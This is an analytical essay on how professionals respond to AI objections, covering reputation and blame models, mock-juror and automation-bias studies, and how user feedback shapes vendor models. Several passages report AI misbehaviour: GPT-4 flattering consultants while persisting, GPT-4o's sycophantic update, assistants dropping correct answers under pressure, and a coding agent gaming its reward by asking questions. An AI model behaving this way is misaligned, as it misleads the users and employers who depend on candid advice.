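Whether changing one's mind is embarrassing can depend on the reason for the disagreement. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a professional and an AI might disagree. In an *attention difference*, the AI has noticed something the professional missed, such as a contract clause. In a *comprehension difference*, both have seen the same facts but interpret them differently, as when a hiring manager treats an employment gap as a warning sign and the AI calculates that it predicts nothing. The hiring manager who gives way is admitting that the AI has better judgement, while the professional who missed the clause only has to admit an oversight.

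Li and colleagues build a model of career concerns on this distinction. Suppose a doctor is either highly skilled at interpretation or less skilled. A highly skilled doctor always knows which finding matters, while a less skilled one is worse than the AI at telling. The doctor knows her own skill level, but her head of department doesn't. She records her observations and an initial diagnosis, sees the AI's recommendation and makes a final decision. The head of department sees all of this, along with any reasons the AI gives, but never learns whether the diagnosis was right. The doctor cares only whether the head of department thinks she is highly skilled.

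Suppose that a doctor and the AI interpret the same findings differently. A highly skilled doctor should keep her diagnosis, and a less skilled one should switch. But if every doctor did this, switching would prove that a doctor was less skilled. Less skilled doctors therefore keep their diagnoses too, and the hospital loses the benefit of the AI's judgement when its doctors most need it. Oversights don't create this problem, because highly skilled doctors also switch when they have missed something.

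The distinction fits earlier research that Li and colleagues cite. In that research, radiologists relied on AI more for lung cancer, where the main difficulty is spotting a nodule, than for breast imaging, where the main difficulty is interpreting what they see.

Surprisingly, the model implies that hiding the AI's reasons can make decisions more accurate. If nobody can see why the AI disagrees, a doctor has to consider that she may have missed something. This can persuade even a highly skilled doctor to switch to the AI's diagnosis, so switching no longer reveals who is less skilled. But highly skilled doctors then sometimes abandon correct diagnoses.

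This example uses invented figures for 100 disagreements between doctors and an AI about interpretation. Highly skilled doctors are always right, and the AI is right in three-quarters of its disagreements with less skilled doctors. The table gives the number of correct final decisions.

| | 20 of the 100 involve highly skilled doctors | 40 of the 100 involve highly skilled doctors |
|---|---|---|
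| Only less skilled doctors switch | 80 | 85 |
| Nobody switches (reasons visible) | 40 | 55 |
| Everybody switches (reasons hidden) | 60 | 45 |

Hiding the reasons helps when few doctors are highly skilled and hurts when many are. Li and colleagues prove this more generally. In both columns, however, the result is far worse than if doctors did what was most accurate.

The problem is probably smaller in most workplaces than in the model, because doctors care about more than reputation and their mistakes often come to light. Li and colleagues show that a doctor has less reason to resist the AI's advice if she cares somewhat about being right and the evaluator eventually learns the right answer. Letting doctors consult the AI privately before they record a decision can also help. This seems to suit candid AI better than hiding its reasons, since a doctor needs those reasons to check whether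 an objection is sound.

### Blame for overriding the AI

Fear of blame pushes in the opposite direction. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model someone who must choose between a safe action and a risky one. For example, an emergency doctor might be deciding whether to admit a patient, which is safe, or send him home, which is risky. Let *c*₁ be the cost of admitting a patient who would have been fine, and *c*₂ the cost of sending home one who is seriously ill. Without a recommendation, the doctor minimises the expected loss by sending the patient home if the probability of serious illness is at most

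*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If the AI recommends admission and she sends home a patient who turns out to be seriously ill, she suffers an additional personal loss, Δ₂. This might be an audit, or a complaint that quotes the AI. She will now send the patient home only if the probability of serious illness is at most

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₂).

A matching penalty, Δ₁, applies when the decision-maker wrongly chooses the safe action after the AI recommended the risky one. In either case, the decision-maker loses more from an error made against a recommendation than from the same error made without one.

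Suppose a needless admission costs $1,000 and a wrong discharge costs $9,000, so the doctor should discharge anyone whose risk is 10% or less. The AI recommends admitting a patient. After examining him and considering the AI's recommendation, she puts his risk at 6%. Discharging him has an expected cost of $540 (6% of $9,000), and admitting him has an expected cost of $940 (94% of $1,000), so she believes the AI is wrong and he should go home.

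But if Δ₂ is $15,000, her threshold falls from 10% to 4%. Discharging him would then cost her an expected $1,440 (6% of $24,000), so she admits him. The hospital loses $400 on average because its doctor followed advice she didn't believe.

Any penalty above about $6,700 would have changed her decision, even if she felt the hospital's losses as her own. If she bears only 5% of them, the difference between the two options is worth $20 to her instead of $400, and a penalty of about $330 is enough. Professionals whose share of error costs is below the break-even share are therefore also the ones whose decisions blame can most easily change.

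McLaughlin and Spiess show that larger penalties make people follow recommendations more and never make the organisation better off. In some cases, giving a recommendation is worse than giving none, because the professional stops using what only she knows. The damage tends to be greatest in hard cases, where any choice carries a substantial risk of error. One remedy is for the AI to make no recommendation when it is unsure, as a candid AI would.

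### What mock jurors punish

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that professionals face a greater legal risk when AI contradicts them. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public considered hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case about a missed brain bleed, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

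Bernstein thinks people may assume that AI is always right. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed a bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. That fell to a third when participants were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

Jurors also seem to care about how carefully the radiologist considered the AI's warning. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, in which 75% found fault with a radiologist who read the scan only once before overriding the AI, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

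Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, make it possible to separate blame for ignoring the AI from blame for the treatment itself. Their participants read about a cancer patient whom chemotherapy had harmed. The doctor had given either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was. The averages for 1,202 American laypeople were:

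| | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave the nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Going against the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. This is close to a direct measurement of the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, since the treatment and the harm were the same whether or not the doctor followed the AI. Among 248 physicians in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts, the drop varied more by dose. It was about three-quarters of a point for the nonstandard dose and a statistically insignificant 0.24 points for the standard one.

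Following an AI's advice does not always reduce a doctor's blame, because jurors also give credit for standard care. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, American participants rated accepting and rejecting its advice about equally reasonable (5.16 and 5.03). *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had found the same pattern among 2,000 American adults. Fear of blame should therefore make a doctor heed an AI that points out a departure from the guidelines, but not necessarily one that says the guidelines are wrong for a particular patient.

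These are reactions to short written cases, without lawyers or jury deliberation, and they may not predict verdicts. Insurers also pay nearly all malpractice damages, so a doctor's own loss would come mostly from the stress of a lawsuit and the harm to her reputation.

### Why a stored objection may be unwelcome

An AI's objection can stay on file for years, whereas a colleague's spoken doubts usually leave no record. If a radiologist overrides a correct warning, the record will help the patient's lawyer. She might therefore prefer an AI that doesn't raise such warnings, depending on how often she expects to follow them.

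Suppose she misses 100 brain bleeds over many years, every uncorrected miss leads to a lawsuit, and real juries behave like the mock ones. She loses about 50 cases if the AI flags none of the bleeds. If it flags all of them, she loses about three-quarters of the cases in which she overrode it. That comes to about 38 losses if she heeds 50 flags and overrides 50, but 60 if she heeds only 20 and overrides 80.

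A radiologist is legally safer with a candid AI than with a silent one only if she acts on more than a third of its correct objections. If she acts on fewer, the silent AI is legally safer for her, though her patients are still better off with the candid one. The professionals who most resist correction therefore have the strongest legal reason to want an AI that doesn't correct them.

### Who owns the decision

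An objection can also threaten a professional's control over the decision. A doctor who has to answer for a diagnosis may want it to be her own, and may be more willing to revise it if someone else shares the responsibility.

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 licensed physicians, who each diagnosed ten written cases from the question bank of China's medical licensing exam. The physicians gave an initial diagnosis, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their own if the two differed. Before starting, three of the four groups read a statement about how physicians and the AI's developers would divide responsibility. One made the physician fully responsible, and another split responsibility equally. A third, "dynamic" arrangement reminded physicians of their accountability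 when they and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) | Willingness to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 | Lower |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 | Lower |
| Equal split | 49.6% | 0.38 | Higher |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.04 | Higher |

Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups revised their diagnoses more often than the others and were less inclined to credit the result entirely to themselves. But only the dynamic group became more accurate. The equal group had the fewest correct diagnoses, although the difference between it and the group with no statement narrowly missed statistical significance. Willingness to revise is therefore a poor measure of whether professionals use objections well. Sharing responsibility may make it easier for physicians to abandon a diagnosis without making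 them more careful about choosing a new one.

Full responsibility had no detectable effect on accuracy, which seems to count against the idea that people who face consequences for their errors make better use of correction. But the responsibility was hypothetical, and no physician stood to lose anything by being wrong. Each group also had only 24 physicians, and the improvement in the dynamic group could be from about 4 to 21 percentage points. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, so the reminder may have worked simply by making them think again at the right moment.

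### When reputation wins and when blame does

A professional has reason to ignore an AI's objections to protect her reputation, but also to obey them to avoid blame. None of these experiments put both pressures on the same people, but a simple calculation shows what the balance between them depends on.

Suppose that either the professional or the AI is right, and she thinks the AI is right with probability *q*. Let *e* be what an ordinary error costs her personally, and *R* the cost to her reputation of visibly giving way. Let *B* be the extra blame she expects if she overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone traces the error to her override. Overriding the AI costs her *q* × (*e* + *B*) on average, and giving way costs her *R* + (1 − *q*) × *e*. She should give way if

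*q* > (*e* + *R*) / (2*e* + *B*).

If she didn't care about reputation or blame, she would give way whenever the AI was more likely than not to be right. Concern for her reputation raises that threshold, and fear of blame lowers it. The threshold ends up above even odds if *R* is more than half of *B*. Blame counts for only half because, at even odds, she is wrong to override the AI only half the time, whereas her reputation suffers every time she gives way.

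For example, suppose an ordinary error costs a professional $500, deferring to the AI costs her $200 in reputation, and a mistaken override costs her a further $10,000 if it is traced to her. If the chance of tracing is 1%, she defers only when she is at least 64% sure that the AI is right. If the chance is 10%, she defers at 35%, and so follows some advice that she thinks is probably wrong. If every error cost her $10,000 instead of $500, she would defer at between 48% and 51% in both cases, because the cost of being wrong would far outweigh the cost to her reputation.

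So whether a professional gives way to the AI depends mainly on who can see her do it, and on whether anyone will later discover that she should have. If a radiologist overrides a warning about a brain bleed, the harm may be obvious within days and the warning is on file, so the risk of blame will probably outweigh her reluctance to give way. A bank analyst's valuation may take years to prove wrong, and by then a fall in the market could explain the error. If her manager would see her give way now, she has more reason to stand by her number.

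## How professionals respond when the AI is wrong

Employers who reward staff for deferring to the AI, so that they ignore fewer of its correct objections, will also lead them to accept more of its mistakes. Experiments suggest that staff already accept many.

### Accepting a wrong answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what to do next. The AI, which was simulated, suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms, which built up the radiologists' trust, and the wrong one for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

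| Radiologists | AI suggested the right category | AI suggested the wrong category |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and they still chose a wrong category more than half the time when the AI did. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The comparison also used different mammograms, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

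An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also spent less time looking at those cancers. The study was small, but it matters for buyers because a sycophantic AI fails in a similar way, by leaving out an objection it should have made. A doctor who uses such a tool may check less carefully than they would without it.

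*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

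Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The errors affected only half of the cases, so the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large as the overall drop. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the altered ones.

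Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the results cannot show whether training works; physicians might have done even worse without it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the shortfall combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

### Evidence that the AI is wrong

The physicians in those experiments had no feedback that could have exposed the AI's errors. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians such feedback. In two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. Half the patients had an AI's label of "highly sensitive" to a new drug, and half had a label of low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

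The labels gave no information about how well the drug would work. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally well for both groups | Drug does nothing |
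|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Perhaps the physicians didn't notice partly because following the labels produced results that seemed to confirm them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and only about 14 of the other 30, because more of the first group got the drug. Their failure to notice is harder to excuse in the second experiment, where a physician who treated patients at the average rate would have left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and seen about 13 of them recover anyway.

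The task was artificial, since doctors normally know much more about a patient than a label. Vinas and colleagues also think participants probably assumed that someone had validated the AI. But many employees will assume the same about a tool their employer has bought, and a hospital cannot count on its doctors to discover from experience that the assumption is false.

### Candour and stubbornness

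Users can also question a chatbot's answer, but that doesn't always help. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend for investment, and the researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics in its favour. When they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user.

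A candid AI changes its position when the user presents good evidence but not when the user is merely displeased, whereas a stubborn AI doesn't change its position in either case. Some buyers might even welcome a stubborn AI, since it looks at first like the opposite of a sycophantic one.

| What the user offers | Candid AI | Sycophantic AI | Stubborn AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence or a sound argument | Changes its answer | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |
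| Displeasure or repetition | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |

Suppose an AI tells a lawyer that a contract clause is unenforceable. A candid AI should keep its answer if she replies that she has relied on such clauses for years, but change it if she supplies a recent ruling that upheld an identical clause. A firm choosing a model needs to test it with good counterarguments as well as unsupported complaints. Otherwise, the firm cannot distinguish candour from stubbornness and might buy a tool that never admits a mistake.

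GPT-4's responses as a whole kept defending its original recommendation, but they could also be flattering. One reply to a consultant included the words "You are correct in your assessment". An agreeable tone therefore doesn't show that a model has considered an argument, and a professional who feels that the AI has listened may stop checking.

The study is weaker evidence that GPT-4 rejected good arguments. Stephen Downes, an education researcher, objects that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case GPT-4 was not wrong to defend a reasonable recommendation. Walsh also doesn't say how many consultants the model won over. Stackpole (2026), in the *Harvard Business Review*, puts the number of consultants at 244, perhaps by including some who never challenged the model. Many users may never argue with the model at all. In a 2023 experiment at BCG, even participants who had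 been warned that GPT-4 could be wrong did not challenge its output, according to Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023).

GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and later models may respond quite differently when challenged. In Naveed and Fain's 2026 tests, the ordinary assistant often abandoned correct answers when a simulated user kept challenging them. Buyers should probably expect both failures and test the model they intend to use.

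### When explanations help

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether having an AI explain itself helps professionals tell when it is wrong.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

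Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors notice the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this. The table gives ranges because they reported separate rates for sound and flawed explanations.

| Format | Cases where GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong | Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis | Radiologists rejected a right diagnosis |
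|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 5 of 20 | 25–31% | 10–19% |
| List of five | 7 of 20 | 63–80% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30% | 6–9% |

Reasoning made radiologists far less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis than the list did. They followed wrong diagnoses almost as often with reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, but reasoning helped them accept correct ones. The version of GPT-4 that reasoned step by step got one more case right than the version that gave a bare diagnosis, which explains part of the gain. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, reasoning had no significant effect.

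The radiologists may not have examined the reasoning very closely either. They accepted correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the explanation contained errors and 91% when it was sound. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list may instead have done harm by looking complete, since five named options discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth.

The other study, by Orson Xu and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. It tested how nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department at Columbia (DBMI), reports that fluent explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points from the same baseline, the explanations help laypeople on average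 only when the AI is right more than 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis, but medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In both, explanations did not make qualified doctors noticeably more likely to accept a single wrong diagnosis. The people misled by the explanations lacked the knowledge to check them. Xu interprets this to mean that an expert compares an explanation with what she already knows, whereas a novice may treat the explanation as evidence. Many employees fall between the two, such as trainees and specialists working outside their field. A tax lawyer who reads an AI's fluent account of employment law may be closer to the layperson than to the doctor.

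### Accepting too much and too little

Other results suggest that doctors don't follow AI enough. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

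These findings are compatible with the studies of automation bias because people follow right advice and wrong advice at two separate rates, so the same person can make both kinds of error. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the average radiologist who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed about one wrong diagnosis and rejected about one right diagnosis in 20 cases.

An employer who asks for more deference usually raises both rates. In the invented example at the start, the AI raised 80 correct objections and 45 mistaken ones, and an error cost $10,000. If professionals heed a fraction *h* of the correct objections and a fraction *m* of the mistaken ones, and each mistaken objection they heed creates an error, then

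net errors averted = 80 × *h* − 45 × *m*.

| Correct objections heeded | Mistaken objections heeded | Net errors averted | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | None | 40 | $400,000 |
| Three-quarters | Half | 37.5 | $375,000 |
| All | All | 35 | $350,000 |

So professionals who heed only half of the correct objections, but none of the mistaken ones, save the firm more than professionals who obey the AI every time. More generally, if a fraction *p* of objections are correct, extra deference pays only when

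*p* × (rise in *h*) > (1 − *p*) × (rise in *m*).

In the example, *p* is 64%, so extra deference loses money if *m* rises more than about 1.8 times as fast as *h*. Extra deference is even worse when the professional is more accurate than the AI. The doctor in the earlier example was right 90% of the time and her AI 80% of the time, so complete deference would add 100 errors per 1,000 diagnoses.

The employer wants a bigger gap between *h* and *m*. The size of that gap might depend on whether professionals judged the case before seeing the AI's answer, how hard the answer is to check, and how experienced they are.

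### Judging first

The most direct evidence on timing comes from the dermatology study, in which clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement deferred to it more. For physicians, the effect was especially strong when the suggestion came with an explanation. This fits Vinas and colleagues' experiments, in which participants saw the AI's label before making any decision. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists also had the AI's suggestion before they settled on a category.

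People who answer before seeing the AI's advice seem to rely on it too little, partly because they then trust advice that confirms their answer. The freelancers in Almog's study often kept their own answers when a more accurate AI disagreed, even when nobody was watching. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but barely helped those who had. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial may have dismissed good suggestions for the same reason, though the trial did not test this.

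Professionals who make their own judgement first therefore seem to defer less to both good and bad advice. None of these studies clearly shows that judging first helps them tell the two apart. This is a problem for candid AI because its objections arrive after someone has made a judgement, when people are least inclined to listen. When the AI drafts the first answer, the risk is that people accept it too readily. Associates at the same law firm could approve an AI-written memo with little scrutiny and dismiss the AI's corrections to a memo they wrote themselves.

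The harm to the employer depends on whether staff or the AI usually judges first. If staff judge first, most of the harm comes from correct AI objections that they ignore. If the AI judges first, most of it comes from AI errors that staff don't notice, and the employer may also lose the independent opinion it employs a professional to give.

### How hard the answer is to check

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that users defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Sánchez suggests that this could also explain why AI has been more useful in screening than in open-ended diagnosis. During a colonoscopy, a tool can mark a suspicious spot that the doctor can easily inspect, while checking a whole diagnosis can take almost as much reasoning as making one. In one trial, such a colonoscopy tool raised the share of procedures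 that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

But the difficulty of checking advice cannot explain whether people rely on it too much or too little. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' study also had advice that was hard to check, and they apparently used it too little. A plausible interpretation is that people who can't check an answer rely on their own view if they have already formed one, and on the AI's if they haven't. Difficulty would then determine how badly they separate good advice from bad, and whether they formed a view before seeing the AI's answer would determine which kind of mistake they make.

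Vinas and colleagues' results are a partial exception, since the physicians had all the evidence they needed. To use it properly, however, they had to keep track of recovery rates for treated and untreated patients under both labels, with no notes or totals on the screen. A bank whose analysts see only one forecast at a time may have the same problem.

When an AI's answers are hard to check, the employer has to pay for either the checking or the errors. If writing a legal memo takes five hours and checking the AI's memo takes four, the tool saves the firm one hour per memo. A firm that budgets to save all five hours has left no time for checking.

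### Experience

Experience seems to help professionals notice when the AI is wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, all three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI was right, but the most experienced group did much better when it was wrong. These radiologists were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more sceptical, although there were only five of them. Medical students also deferred more to the AI in the dermatology study, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often.

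The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had been in practice for an average of 13 and 11 years, yet they made the same mistakes as members of the public had made in an earlier version of the task. The disease and drug were invented, so the physicians had no knowledge to check the AI against, and their experience may not have helped much. Expertise in the particular question, rather than seniority, probably protects people from such mistakes.

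That expertise may also fade. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% before their centres adopted AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only the three months on either side of adoption and was not randomised, so changes in the patients could explain the drop. If the endoscopists' skill did decline, employers could slowly lose the expertise they rely on to catch the AI's mistakes.

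When inexperienced professionals use AI, supervision becomes more important but looks less necessary. A trainee with a good AI may produce work that looks like a senior colleague's. If a partner reviews it less carefully for that reason, the person most likely to notice an error may miss it.

### What the mistakes cost an employer

When professionals accept an AI's wrong advice, their employer can end up worse off than if it had bought nothing. Suppose a screening programme's patients have 100 cancers and its AI misses ten of them. If the readers' detection rate on those ten falls from 71% to 39%, as in the eye-tracking study, they miss about three cancers that they would have found unaided. To make up for this, the AI has to raise detection among the other 90 by about 3.6 percentage points.

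Real screening can comfortably meet that standard. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. A few mistakes from automation bias can be acceptable when the AI is good enough. Those mistakes may still be expensive in court. Sánchez cites a report that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

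Under-reliance wastes the benefit the employer has paid for. This loss is easy to overlook because an error the AI would have prevented looks like any other unless someone checks the record of its objections. A stubborn AI adds to the harm from both over-reliance and under-reliance. Staff lose time challenging it, and may learn either to give in or to stop asking.

The balance also changes as models improve. If the AI in the example raised the same 80 correct objections but only nine mistaken ones, following all of them would prevent a net 71 errors, more than the 40 prevented by professionals who carefully follow half. An employer could then reasonably ask for more deference, but only if it had measured the tool's accuracy on its own cases. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently.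 When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

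## How a user's wish for agreement reaches the product

A professional who dislikes an AI's objections can ignore them, but her dislike may also lead the vendor to build a tool that objects less. Even when her employer pays, the vendor may respond to users' ratings, how much they use the tool, and which answers they check.

### Training on ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' approval shapes a model's behaviour. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and trains it to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users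 like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and its use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

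In an invented example, an analyst submits a flawed valuation, and the model can write a candid response or an agreeable one. The candid response scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while the agreeable one scores 0.7 and 0.85. Training favours the candid response as long as approval makes up less than about 44% of the total weight. If approval starts at 20% and two changes each add 15 percentage points, either change alone leaves the candid response ahead. Both together raise the weight to 50%, so training favours the agreeable response, and a company that tested the changes one at a time would miss the problem.

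OpenAI's standard tests of the combined update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It completed the launch on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when users' reactions are positive.

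OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that people tire of, but it would help less with an error that nobody discovers, because a lawyer can be satisfied for years with a tool that never mentioned the error.

When an employer pays, the ratings that shape the model may come mostly from people outside the organisation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out. Even if they opt out, it may train on the whole of any conversation in which they rate a response. By default it does not train on business customers' data, and OpenAI makes the same promise for its health-care product. So a doctor's rating in her hospital's account does not normally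 train the model, whether it favours flattery or candour. But if the vendor builds its business and consumer products on the same model, the hospital still gets behaviour shaped by the public's ratings.

Users can also influence the product through public pressure rather than ratings. Computer Weekly's *How can enterprise AI be made less sycophantic?* reports that users objected when OpenAI released the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, and that the company promised to make future versions "warmer and friendlier".

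Some vendors of professional tools train their models on users' reactions. Cursor, a coding tool, suggests a programmer's next edit and trains the model behind those suggestions on which ones people accept or reject. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar method for Cursor's coding agent in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They collect users' reactions, convert them into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In one comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

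An edit that survives in working code is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, because bad code often fails. Even so, the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A legal tool trained on lawyers' reactions could similarly learn to ask another question instead of saying that a brief is wrong, and the firm might never notice. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which could learn both a firm's good habits and what its staff don't like to hear.

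### Usage and renewal

Employers often know more about how much their staff use an AI tool than about how many errors it prevents. Microsoft gives business customers a dashboard showing adoption of Copilot, its workplace assistant, with benchmarks and survey results for larger customers. The *Adoption & Optimisation Guide* from Redress Compliance, a software-licensing consultancy, advises employers to use such data to decide whether to buy more Copilot licences, reassign them or cut them at renewal. In the deployments the firm had assessed, 35–50% of licensed staff had used Copilot fewer than five times in the past month. The firm estimates that this wastes $630,000 to $900,000 a year for an employer with 5,000 licences.

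Vendors have a reason to avoid annoying users, even if the employer values candour, because the employer can cancel licences that go unused. Suppose a bank pays $360 a year for each of 1,000 licences, and a more candid version of the tool drives away 50 analysts. The bank cancels their licences, and the vendor loses $18,000 a year. If the candid version also prevents two $10,000 errors, it saves the bank $20,000, but the usage dashboard shows only that 50 people stopped using the tool.

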